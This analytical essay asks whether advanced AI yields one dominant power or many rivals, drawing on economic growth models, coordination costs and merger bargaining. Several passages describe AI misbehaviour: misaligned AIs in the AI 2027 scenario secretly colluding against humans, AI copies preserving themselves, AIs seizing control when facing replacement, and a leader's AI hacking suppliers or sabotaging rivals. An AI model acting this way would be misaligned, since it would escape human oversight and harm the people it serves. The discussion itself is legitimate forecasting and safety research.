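The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that Britain's followers caught up largely by copying. He concludes that a country with more than half of world output could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. Its government would have to stop companies from making profitable sales abroad, which would leave the country poorer in the short run. Shutting out other democracies would also offend many Americans. He thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the US and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try to outgrow the rest of the world.

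Even a country with an overwhelmingly large economy might not be able to control the others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the US economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the US can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. A country with nearly all of world output might well develop the means to disable a rival's nuclear forces, but doing so would be an act of war, and outgrowing the world was appealing because it required no aggression.

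### One company, or one small country

Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but he still finds it surprisingly plausible that one could. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might gain one by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying up most of the world's chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control almost all of the world's skilled thinking, but very few of its factories, machines and vehicles.

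The world's stock of this physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. The company would have to start with a smaller stock and make it reproduce. Davidson generously allows it $1 trillion of capital and nine months before a rival matches its AI. If the capital doubles every month, then

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

and the company owns more than everyone else, provided that the rest of the world has stood still in the meantime.

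The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. If the capital doubled once a year, nine months would turn $1 trillion into $1.7 trillion. A year is the more likely figure, at least to begin with. *The industrial explosion*, a 2025 essay by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that with current physical technology and plenty of AI labour, the number of robots might double in about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson at first thought monthly doubling unlikely for this reason. He later decided that he should have counted from after a software intelligence explosion, when the company's AIs would be much better at designing machines, so he took the case more seriously.

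Kokotajlo thought Davidson was still too cautious, and the two argued about it in comments on the essay. Kokotajlo claimed that even a small nation could outgrow the world if left alone. He thought a six-month lead in a very fast intelligence explosion could be enough for a country as small as Israel, or for a single company. If technology were advancing at 100 times its normal pace, six months would bring 50 years of ordinary military progress. But when he gave Israel 5% of the world's computing power and the US more than ten times that, he admitted that the US would catch up quickly.

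Davidson conceded that rivals six months behind might be unable to keep up during the explosion. But software improvements must eventually slow down, and the rivals would soon have AIs about as good as the leader's. If the leader still needed years to build its robots and factories, the rivals would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expected the industrial boom to overlap with the software one, so that the leader would already own more than half of the world's useful capital when its rivals caught up.

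They also disagreed about suppliers. Davidson argued that a company such as ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader's AIs could hack ASML, buy it or hire away its suppliers. Davidson thought this would take many months, since much of ASML's knowledge is on machines with no internet connection or in its employees' heads. He was more impressed by the suggestion that the leader might sabotage other AI projects for years, which would leave ASML with no runner-up to wait for.

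Davidson also asked why Israel would win in Kokotajlo's example, since its AI company would do most of its business abroad. Unless the government took charge of the whole effort, Israel would outgrow the world only if the company could do so alone.

By the end, Davidson thought the most plausible way for a company to outgrow the rest was to have a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that started at about a month and kept falling. Its capital would have to double every 17 days on average to pass $400 trillion in six months. He would still bet against this, but less confidently than before. In Kokotajlo's fastest route, superhuman AIs design and build nanoscale robots in under three months. Kokotajlo put the chance of this between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%.

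### What most economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters about the US economy. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year. Under a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist forecast growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050.

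At 3.5% a year, output takes 20 years to double. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same survey, the economists' 80% range for the rapid scenario ran from 1% to 7%. Even at 7%, doubling takes about ten years, whereas Davidson's argument depends on output doubling about every two years. To explain their doubts, the economists pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, that power stations and data centres take years to build, and that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

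The survey closed in February 2026, before much of the evidence that AI research was speeding up had appeared. That evidence might change the 14% chance the economists gave the rapid scenario. It matters less for the 3.5% figure, which is already conditional on AI being extremely capable. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about how such AI would affect the economy, and much less about whether it will arrive.

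Other forecasts vary widely but leave a similar gap. The Council of Economic Advisers collected estimates that AI would raise output by between about 1% and 45%, mostly over ten years. Even 45% over ten years adds slightly less than four percentage points to annual growth. All these estimates assume that AI only partly replaces human labour. The Council also cites a 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which AI replaces human labour completely and the economy grows by 45% a year, fast enough to double in under two years, but it treats AGI as outside its scope.

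*The AI Industrial Explosion* concludes that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen. The survey only partly fits this conclusion. The economists kept their forecast at 3.5% even when they imagined robots that could work in any factory in the world, but they were free to assume that regulation and slow adoption would keep most of those robots out of factories.

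## The view that AIs combine because coordination becomes cheap

The arguments from self-improvement and from economic growth both depend on a leader whose advantage keeps widening. Consolidation might also happen without such a leader, if AIs can work together much more easily than people can. Wei Dai has defended two versions of this idea. An organisation staffed by copies of one AI, which carry out people's orders, might keep growing until it runs the whole economy. Separate AIs with goals of their own might also strike a bargain to merge.

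### What stops firms and states from growing

Large firms can spread their fixed costs over more output, but the difficulty of managing employees does much to stop the biggest firm from taking over. Employees want promotion, shorter hours or a larger department as well as the company's success, so the company pays managers to watch them, and then more managers to watch the managers. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the principal (here the owner) can't see everything the agent (the employee) does, and the two want different things.

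Hidden information also causes losses between firms. Suppose a monopolist can make a part for $2. One customer would pay up to $10 for it, and another would pay up to $4. The monopolist would make a profit of $8 by charging $10 and selling one part, but only $4 by charging $4 and selling two. It therefore charges $10, and the second customer goes without a part worth twice what it cost to make. Charging each customer a different price would fix this, but if the monopolist asked them what the part was worth, both would name a low figure.

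These costs tend to rise faster than headcount. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) points out that if n units all deal directly with one another, there are n(n − 1) links between them. Ten units have 90 links and 100 units have 9,900. If every unit deals only with a head office, there are n links, but the head office then has to understand what all the units are doing, and human managers can absorb only a limited amount of information. Governments have the same problem. Bostrom accepted in 2005 that some kinds of singleton would need extra layers of bureaucracy, which might cost more than the coordination was worth.

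### One AI in every job

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai imagines a company in which every worker is an AI that wants what the chief executive wants. The workers would have no reason to shirk, hide mistakes or fight over budgets, so almost all the costs of conflicting interests would disappear. If copies of one AI ran both the monopolist and its customers, the copies could tell each other what the part was worth, and both sales would go through. Dai concludes that such companies could grow much bigger than today's. He sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why one AI shouldn't run everything.

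Dai later compared this with an earlier paper by Carl Shulman on emulations, which are digital copies of human minds. A company of emulations could fill every job with copies of one person, who would agree with each other but be bad at many of the jobs. Or it could copy the best person for each job, but then its workers would have conflicts again. Dai thinks an AI could probably avoid this choice, because its copies could learn different jobs and still have the same goals. Copying would also let a company expand quickly. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes hiring and training as severe bottlenecks for today's firms, whereas a firm of AIs could make as many copies of a good worker as its chips could run.

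Dai expected some countries to see the advantage, nationalise their whole economies and put them under one AI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader. Countries that refused would fall behind. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in the discussion under *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, asked what countries compete on. He argued that inefficient companies go bankrupt, but inefficient countries usually survive unless there is a war. Dai replied that such countries would survive but lose influence over the future. He thought leaders' desire for power and prestige would push them towards centralisation long before that. He also recalled that many people in the West favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to outperform theirs, though he admitted that this was a warning against forecasting from theory.

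Shah thought a government was much more likely than a company to end up in this position, because competition law already keeps companies from growing too powerful. Dai thought such laws exist partly because oversized companies are inefficient, so countries would have less reason to keep them if that changed. But he granted that voters who fear concentrated power would still want them. Shah's main worry was an authoritarian regime that its people could no longer remove.

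### Would one AI be so efficient?

The efficiency argument depends on the copies keeping the same goals. They start out identical, but a copy that runs a mine for five years and a copy that negotiates with foreign governments will have very different memories. If they keep learning on the job, their goals could drift apart too. The owner could regularly replace them with fresh copies of the original, but would lose some of what they had learned. Monitoring them for drift would bring back some of the work that copying removes.

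Identical goals can also conflict. Copies of an AI agree if they all want the whole company to prosper, but compete for the same budget if each wants its own division to prosper. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, describes something similar. Its individual AI copies don't mind being shut down, but medium-sized groups of copies try to preserve themselves and expand their influence, much as departments do in human organisations.

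Copies of one AI would share its mistakes as well as its goals. Suppose ten independent firms each have a 1% chance every year of making a blunder that destroys them. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in 100 billion billion. If copies of one AI run all ten and share its flaws, that chance could be as high as 1%, and at that rate a collapse within a century would be more likely than not. Bostrom made a similar point about singletons in 2005. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, others can overtake it, its people can leave and better ideas can come in from abroad. A bad singleton has no such protection, although a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it. Competition might not correct this weakness in time, because a unified economy would save on monitoring every year and might not suffer from a shared flaw for decades.

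Another objection to central planning would apply even if the planning were done by perfectly honest copies. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is local, short-lived or hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this objection because it turns local know-how into data that a head office can copy, and because it can process far more data than a human manager. A shopkeeper may once have known better than a distant executive which customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now know this better than the shopkeeper by analyzing its sales data.

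They model a head office and two local managers, who each decide how much effort to invest. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, it is best for them to own their shops and equipment. They would then still have an income if they fell out with the head office, so they put in more effort. Once the knowledge can move, central ownership is sure to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is the factor by which joint direction raises the return on a manager's effort, and α is the fraction of that return the manager could get alone. If managers could get nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough. If they could get half, central ownership would be sure to win only if coordination multiplied the return by more than 2.5. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find that early evidence largely fits.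 But existing studies of growing concentration mostly concern older information technology, which can't do all the thinking a manager does.

Communication problems also make coordination harder. Shah had worked in large companies, and the trouble there was that the company's plan, to the extent it had one, was too big and complicated to understand, not that his goals differed from his employer's. Dai answered with a model from Robin Hanson, in which each division works like a separate company and the chief executive steps in only for the rare gains that need coordination. A merged company organised like this should do at least as well as its parts did separately. Shah pointed out that divisions with no outside competitors lose a useful test of their performance, though he guessed that the loss was small. By the end he was more convinced that conflicting interests are the bigger problem. Dai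 still had some doubt, because Hanson had also written that people with perfectly matched values can coordinate badly.

If one AI ran everything through divisions with their own prices and accounts, the result would look more like a market in which nobody lies than like Soviet planning. Ordinary markets may also be getting easier to use. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist to avoid the costs of using the market, and the business school IMD notes that an AI agent can now find a supplier, negotiate terms, draft the contract and monitor delivery. If these costs fall as fast as the costs of running a large firm, firms have no new reason to grow. Dai's argument would then depend on separate owners still having reasons to mislead each other, the one cost that better agents can't remove.

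### Larger units without a winner

Even if one AI would be the most efficient manager, we still wouldn't know whose AI it would be. If many countries have equally capable AI, each can put its own economy under a single system and get the same boost. The world might then have fewer and larger powers, with none gaining on the rest.

One country would pull ahead only if the others couldn't or wouldn't copy its unified control. Suppose two countries start level, and unified control raises the growth of one from 20% to 30% a year. After ten years it is 2.2 times as large as a rival that doesn't copy it. If the rival copies it after two years, the first country stays 1.17 times as large. Easier coordination within each country makes other advantages count for more, but by itself it doesn't turn a few great powers into one. One of them would still have to defeat or outgrow the others, or they would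 have to merge.

### Trade or merge

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses two ways a world with several superintelligent powers could still become a singleton. One is a second technological leap that gives one power a decisive strategic advantage. The other is a treaty that unites the powers, which would let them avoid wars and arms races and share out the resources of space.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that AIs could go further than a treaty. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which means paying to bargain and enforce contracts. Or they can merge and pay to keep the employees of a larger company in line. AIs might avoid both costs by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals:

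U = w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂

Here U₁ and U₂ are the scores the two AIs give to an outcome, and w is the weight they agree to give U₁. The two AIs then hand over everything they own to the new AI. They have to check its goal only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than finding out what an existing AI is really running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

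The weights are harder to bargain over than they look, because a goal can have the larger weight and still receive no resources. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for the first AI's goal and 0.6 for the second's, and each unit of resources adds either 2 points to the first AI's score or 1 point to the second's. A unit is then worth 0.8 to the merged AI if spent on the first goal and 0.6 if spent on the second, so the merged AI spends everything on the first. The two AIs could avoid this by agreeing on shares of resources instead of weights.

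### How much a merger would save

Suppose two rivals together control everything, worth 100 in total. The stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of everything and leave the rest to the winner. The stronger side therefore expects 60% of 80, or 48, from fighting, and the weaker side expects 32. A merger destroys nothing, so the two sides have 20 more to divide than they would after a war. Any deal that gives the stronger side between 48 and 68 is better for both than fighting, and splitting the gain evenly gives them 58 and 42.

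Human rivals have nearly always had such deals available, and they have fought anyway. *Freeing Thucydides*, a LessWrong post, draws on the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell to explain why: rivals conceal their real strength, and they can't bind themselves to keep their promises. Either problem can cancel out the gain from a deal, and that gain is smaller if war does little damage.

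| What the rivals believe | Stronger side expects from war | Weaker side expects from war | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both put the odds at 60–40; war destroys 20% | 48 | 32 | 20 |
| Stronger side puts its own odds at 75%, weaker side puts its own at 50%; war destroys 20% | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Both put the odds at 60–40; war destroys 5% | 57 | 38 | 5 |

AIs that could inspect each other might agree more easily than governments do on each side's chance of winning a war. Making promises credible is harder. Suppose the rivals agree to a 58–42 split, but the stronger side is growing so fast that in a year it would have a 90% chance of winning a war. It would then expect 72 from fighting and would be tempted to break the deal, which would leave the weaker side expecting 8. The weaker side would do better to fight now, when it can expect 32, even though both sides would do better if the deal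 held.

Drawing lots has the same problem. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen considers two AIs whose war would have a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving only the stronger, and a 10% chance of leaving only the weaker. If they instead drew lots that gave the stronger an 80% chance and the weaker a 20% chance, each would double its chance of survival. But the loser of the draw gains nothing by letting the winner delete it, and nobody else is strong enough to make it comply.

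### Can AIs make a deal that holds?

Suppose each side in the 60–40 example thinks the other will keep the bargain with probability q, and expects to get nothing if the other breaks it. The stronger side then needs a share of at least 48/q and the weaker side at least 32/q. These add up to 80/q, which can't exceed 100, so q must be at least 80%. The two sides need to trust each other more before they will merge if a war would do less damage. If it would destroy only 5% of everything, q must be at least 95%.

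An outside referee could provide this trust, but Dai noticed in 2008 that the last two blocs would have nobody left to referee between them. *AI 2027* tells a story in which two AIs combine without a referee. An American AI and a weaker Chinese one have both developed goals their makers never intended. They secretly agree to support each other against the humans, and after an arms race they propose a peace treaty. Both countries replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1. The two governments believe it will serve both nations, but it pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals.

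The replacement happens in stages, and each side checks that the other is keeping up. If one side backs out when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already obeys the treaty, as well as all of its rival's. It could hide some data centres, but that part of its own infrastructure would be searching for them. Both sides have to trust the successor, but they don't have to trust each other. Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider this impossible today, but easy once someone has worked out how to give superintelligent AIs reliable goals.

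Gatlen doubts that the weaker AI could tell whether the stronger one had designed the successor honestly. In the 60–40 example, a weaker side that was only 60% confident that the design was honest would demand 53 of the 100, and the stronger side would rather fight than give up more than 52. Gatlen also thinks an AI's values are so tangled with the rest of its network that extracting and transplanting them accurately would probably take more than a year. By then a more capable AI might have appeared, or humans might have become suspicious.

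Checking can also take more resources than the merger saves. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), another fictional scenario, three AIs agree to divide space 50%, 25% and 25%, with a new AI to enforce the deal. The enforcer has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough chips that can run only the enforcer takes nearly a year. In the meantime, the parties shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and search for hidden data centres. An earlier attempt at the ending, without a joint enforcer, ran into problems. But the idea of the enforcer came from *AI 2027*, so the two scenarios are not independent evidence that rivals would end up with a joint enforcer.

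*Freeing Thucydides* is more hopeful about verification, because a deal only has to be safe enough to be better than the alternative. Superhuman AIs could train a successor together, inspect each other's networks or keep them in joint custody. None of this is foolproof, since a network's contents alone don't reveal how it will behave, and one side could subtly sabotage the successor. Still, the post expects small agreements to grow into comprehensive ones, since each side would rather settle the balance of power permanently than leave it open to challenge.

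A reader objected that as the stakes rise, the fear of losing everything could become intolerable and start a war before anyone reaches a deal. The post concedes that faster change makes promises harder to trust, and that one side might gain a decisive advantage before the others learn to make binding agreements. Voluntary merger is therefore most likely if AIs learn to make such agreements while they are still fairly evenly matched.

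## The view that many AIs persist

Anyone who wants to dominate a world of many AIs has to get far ahead before the others catch up, and Beren Millidge thinks there probably wouldn't be enough time. His 2026 essay is mainly about AIs acting for themselves, but much of it applies equally to the companies that build them.

### Too little time to pull ahead

Millidge expects diminishing returns to intelligence. As developers train larger models, each further cut in prediction error takes a multiple of the resources the last one took. Better algorithms have improved AI by a fairly steady percentage each year, but the effort behind them has probably grown exponentially, so each gain has required more work than the one before.

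He allows that Moore's law, the steady doubling of computer chips' power, may be an exception, because as far as he knows, spending on chip research didn't grow exponentially throughout. It probably isn't one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite research showing that steady progress in semiconductors also took ever more effort. They estimate that each extra unit of AI capability now raises research productivity by about 9%, short of the 15% needed for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the figure is rising.

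Even with steady returns, a leader has to complete many rounds of improvement before its rivals catch up if it is to pull far ahead. Yudkowsky's early work assumed that a round might take seconds or hours. Today, training a successor takes three to six months, so a leader six months ahead would complete one or two rounds. If each round doubled its capability, it would be two to four times as capable as its nearest rival. With one-week rounds, it would complete 26 and be about 67 million times as capable.

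AIs might be able to improve without training a successor, which would weaken this argument. Millidge accepts that an AI might learn continuously, as people do, or rewrite the ordinary software around its neural network much faster than it could retrain the network.

The leader would also have to turn its intelligence into power while still ahead. Elections run on cycles of several years, and Millidge doubts that a company could earn enough in a few months to buy up all the chips. A cyberattack would be quicker. A leader that got into a rival's computers could delete the rival's AI or plant small bugs that spoiled its training. Unlike Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, Millidge thinks cyberwarfare generally favours the defender, but he suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at attacking. Because the leader has to act while it is ahead, a project with no hope of winning the race can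 still help to prevent dominance by staying close behind.

Whether returns diminish also depends on the measure. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare a developer whose spending on computing power grows exponentially with one whose spending stays flat. Both benefit from better chips and shared algorithms. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of exam questions a model gets right, the cheaper model eventually catches up. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, which is very slow.

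The same two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. In this example, a model has a fixed chance of error at each step of a task, and a single error makes the whole task fail.

| Chance of error per step (leader, follower) | Success on a ten-step task | Length of task with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1% | 99%, 90% | 693 steps, 69 steps |
| 0.01%, 0.1% | 99.9%, 99% | 6,931 steps, 693 steps |

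The gap in success rates shrinks from nine percentage points to one, while the gap in task length grows tenfold.

The choice of measure matters, as chess shows. A cheap smartphone can now beat any human at chess, so a stronger program is no better against humans, but it will still beat the phone. Similarly, a rival that needs only a nuclear deterrent or well-defended computers may be safe once it reaches a certain level of capability, however far ahead the leader gets, but one that has to win a direct contest may lose even if it is only slightly weaker.

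### One project against the rest of the world

Robin Hanson has argued with Yudkowsky about runaway AI since 2008. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his view that the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade, after which it may double every few months. He expects this change to happen across the whole world, and doubts that a single project could get far ahead of everyone else.

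Hanson thinks that to dominate, a project would have to out-innovate everyone else combined, a position Kokotajlo argued against in 2019. Hanson adds that everyone else is already trying as hard as they can. He thinks intelligence is made up of many separate skills, so a much more intelligent system would need thousands of better parts. He compares expecting one project to dominate to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and picturing a blacksmith forging it alone. A project that kept its discoveries to itself would have less to sell and less money to grow.

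Hanson bases this on the history of innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says that most progress consists of many small improvements. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly after 1800. He also points to citations of research papers. A few papers in every field get far more citations than the rest, but this pattern is about the same across fields, so he sees no sign that some fields advance in much bigger jumps than others.

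Small improvements can still add up to a sudden jump in power. None of the advances behind the first atomic bomb could have caused a nuclear explosion on its own, but together they raised the yield from zero to about 22 kilotons.

Language models also fit Hanson's pattern poorly. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without various improvements and extrapolated the results to larger ones. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency by 2023. The switch to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data another 3.7. Together, these two advances make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

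A big advance gives one project a lasting lead only if the project can keep it secret. Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it, so the advance did not let one company dominate the field. Robin Hanson thinks that few advances are very large, few improve abilities across the board, and few powerful technologies stay secret for long. He thinks an advance with all three features is rarer still.

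Chips may matter more than secrets. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found differences in know-how between companies, but at the frontier the amount of computing power used in training explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to computing power. This supports Hanson's view that a clever idea is unlikely to make one project dominant, but someone might still become dominant by buying most of the chips. The study relies on a test with a maximum score, and its data predate most of the progress in reasoning models, so secrets may matter more now.

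Hanson's forecasts about the speed of AI now look too slow. In the 2019 interview, he said human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He could still be right that progress will be widely shared, but he based both forecasts on the assumption that AI would develop much like earlier technologies.

### How technology spreads

Copying costs less than inventing because the copier can skip the failures. If an inventor tries ten approaches and one works, a follower who learns which one it was can do the job for about a tenth of the cost. Sometimes a follower only needs to know that an approach works. Davidson's essay for Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. OpenAI's announcement included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to reason, and Davidson believes the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

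Rivals can also learn a leader's technology from its products. They can buy a robot or a chip and take it apart, and they can train their own AI on the answers of any model the leader sells access to. The leader could prevent this by selling nothing, but it would lose the revenue.

AI may also spread technology by being useful abroad. Davidson imagines that the US has the best AI but that most of the world's workers, factories and machines are elsewhere. American AI companies would earn the most by combining their AIs with those resources. An American AI might, for example, tell workers in a German factory how to build advanced robots with their existing machines. If one company had a monopoly on such AI, it could charge enough to take most of the profit. If several companies competed, the German firm might keep most of it. In both cases, the new robots and the next generation they built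 would be in Germany.

American companies might buy the German factories, but the German government could still tax, regulate or seize them. The US government could ban the sale of AI services abroad, but Chinese companies might then take the business.

The spread of technology doesn't help everyone equally. In 1800, Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about a twenty-fifth, even though most of the technology of the industrial revolution stopped being secret long ago. A country needs money, skills and reliable electricity to use what it copies. The spread of technology is therefore more likely to preserve a handful of strong competitors than to make everyone equal.

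### Would AI researchers leak less?

Human researchers spread discoveries when they change jobs, talk to friends, publish papers to advance their careers, and occasionally spy for foreign governments. An AI researcher can't resign and join a competitor, and its owner can read its messages and run it on computers with no outside connection. If AIs did nearly all the research, few humans might understand the leader's latest discoveries well enough to leak them.

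The German example would also work differently if the AI withheld its knowledge. Davidson asks whether American companies could instruct their AIs not to help foreigners copy new technologies. The German workers might then assemble robots they didn't know how to design or repair, and the AI's owner could stop production by withdrawing the AI. Davidson also thinks a company would find it easier than a country to avoid sales that helped its rivals, because companies are usually better coordinated.

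But theft could become more damaging even as it became less common. A defecting scientist takes what one person can remember, while someone who steals a copy of the AI gets the whole research staff and can run as many copies as their chips allow. The leader could also do little to stop a German firm from taking the robots apart, perhaps with help from a slightly weaker AI bought elsewhere. Replacing human researchers with AI would probably slow the spread of ideas from inside the laboratory, but it would do much less to stop their spread through products.

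### Specialists

Several competitors might also survive because each is best at something different. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, from a 2025 talk, uses the example of plankton. They compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be best at everything. Also, when one species becomes very common, others do well by evolving to exploit its weaknesses, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

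If one AI ran 80% of the world's computers, an attacker who found a flaw in it could break into eight times as many computers as if it ran 10%. The most successful AI could therefore face the greatest effort to defeat it.

The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed that advanced AI could consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms, instead of a few general agents. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) reports Rohin Shah's objection that a single system trained on a whole task usually beats one that people have assembled from parts. Shah therefore expects unified agents to overtake the services eventually. Hanson replies that economists have long studied when firms make things themselves and when they buy them. Firms tend to buy whatever they can easily specify in a contract, and smaller firms tend to be more efficient unless there is a particular reason to be large. He adds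 that Marx and Engels also expected a few giant firms to take over the economy.

Specialisation preserves independent competitors only if the specialists have different owners or different goals. Dai argued that one AI could train its copies for different jobs while keeping their goals the same. Millidge similarly observes that a liver cell can be extremely specialised because the body's other cells do everything else. A world could contain thousands of kinds of specialised AI and still be a singleton, just as an animal contains many kinds of cell.

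### Alliances against the strongest

A leader can be stronger than any one rival but weaker than all of them together. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which larger empires get richer and conquer more land. Against the computer, a player who gets ahead usually keeps growing until nobody can stop them. Human opponents see this coming and ally against the leader, and the game often settles into two evenly matched blocs. He expects AIs that emerge at about the same time to behave like the human players.

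Suppose a leader has 40% of the world's power and three rivals have 20% each. Together the rivals outweigh the leader by three to two, but if the leader wins one of them over as an ally, the two of them outweigh the other two by the same margin. The rivals may also have little time to act. If the leader's power doubles every six months and theirs doubles every year, the leader will match all three combined in about seven months.

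Each rival would also prefer the others to do the fighting. AIs that could inspect each other might find it easier to commit to a joint effort, according to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on decentralised AI. But inspection would also make it easier for the allies to merge. An alliance that disarmed the leader and then policed everyone else would be a singleton under Bostrom's definition.

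Alliances could also start the war they are supposed to prevent, since rivals who fear a takeover might attack first, as the Foresight post warns. Several powers might survive such a war, but with terrible losses.

### Governments and antitrust law

Unlike a great power, a company can be broken up by its own government. Davidson expects a company on its way to dominance to lobby hard, fight antitrust cases in court and try to make the government dependent on its services. The government would have a strong reason to resist, since the company could use its growing industrial strength to make weapons.

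To restrain the company, the government has to be stronger than it and willing to act in time. The US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect in 1984. In those ten years, a company that doubled in size every year would grow about a thousandfold. The government could act faster by seizing the company, but it would then have the company's lead as well as its own army, which might bring a singleton closer. The government might also leave the company alone for fear of losing to a foreign competitor. Antitrust law would not help against another state or an AI that had escaped its owners.

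Governments can also favour large companies without meaning to. Hanson points out that complying with regulations often costs a small firm about as much as a large one, and that governments tax trade between firms but not exchanges within them. Both give firms a reason to grow or merge. Changing such rules would be easier than breaking up a very large company, though it would do little to stop a company whose advantage was a much better AI.

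### A crowded field with changing members

Specialisation, alliances and antitrust can keep many competitors in a field without ensuring that any particular one survives. Millidge expects that in a world of many AIs, better ones would replace the first fairly quickly. He sees this as an advantage, because people could learn from the flaws of one AI before building the next.

A world that always has many AIs could still be very insecure for the AIs themselves. If there were ten AIs of similar power, and newcomers replaced three of them at random every year, there would always be ten, but each would have less than a 3% chance of lasting ten years.

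If the AIs follow instructions, this turnover may hardly affect who holds power. A company can replace its AI every few months and keep the same owners. If the AIs act for themselves, each replacement transfers power from one AI to another. An AI that expected a newcomer to replace it soon would have little to lose by trying to seize control. It might also accept a merger that guaranteed its goals some weight in the successor. Rapid turnover could therefore lead to consolidation.

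## Whether a lead grows or shrinks: a model of two competing economies

People who expect one winner usually stress that a lead helps the leader get further ahead, while people who expect many survivors stress that followers can copy the leader. Both could happen at once, so the RAND model that Sytsma published in February 2026 includes both to find out which is stronger. It models two rival economic blocs, a leader and a follower, whose AIs act as instructed.

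The leader has a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback keeps widening its lead, so that the follower can't restore the balance in time for it to matter. This depends on whether the gap is growing, not on its present size. A bloc only 10% richer than its rival might have a decisive economic advantage if the gap is growing, while a bloc five times as rich doesn't have one if the gap is closing. As with a decisive strategic advantage, a leader can have this advantage without using it.

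### Three gaps

The model follows the leader's advantage in three things:

- **Technology (x):** how productive each worker is, whether human or AI.
- **Deployment (z):** how much extra labour the economy gets by putting AI to work.
- **Hardware (h):** the chips, data centres and electricity available to run AI.

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so the ratio is squared whenever the gap doubles. A lead of 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1 after one doubling and 81 to 1 after two. If investment responds quickly to productivity, the gap in income per person, y, is x + z. A leader with twice the technology and three times the labour then has six times the income.

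Once any initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change as follows:

dx/dt = L·z − a·x

dz/dt = Q·x − b·z

dh/dt = I·y − c·h

L is learning from use. A bloc that uses more AI gathers more experience and data, which improve its technology. Q is the extra deployment that results when AI works better. I is the rate at which extra income turns into extra hardware. The decay rates a, b and c show how quickly copying and catch-up investment would close each gap if nothing else affected it. For example, a decay rate of 0.14 halves a log gap in about five years.

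### How use and quality can feed each other

Suppose hardware is plentiful and the leader has a technology gap of x. Its deployment gap widens until the gain from better quality equals the loss from decay. At that point Q·x = b·z, so z is Q·x/b. A deployment gap of that size adds L·Q·x/b to the technology gap each year, while copying takes away a·x. The technology gap therefore grows if

L × Q > a × b

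For a lead to grow, learning from use multiplied by the gain from quality must exceed the product of the two decay rates. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. It doesn't require AIs to improve themselves, and it can work even though each gap would close on its own.

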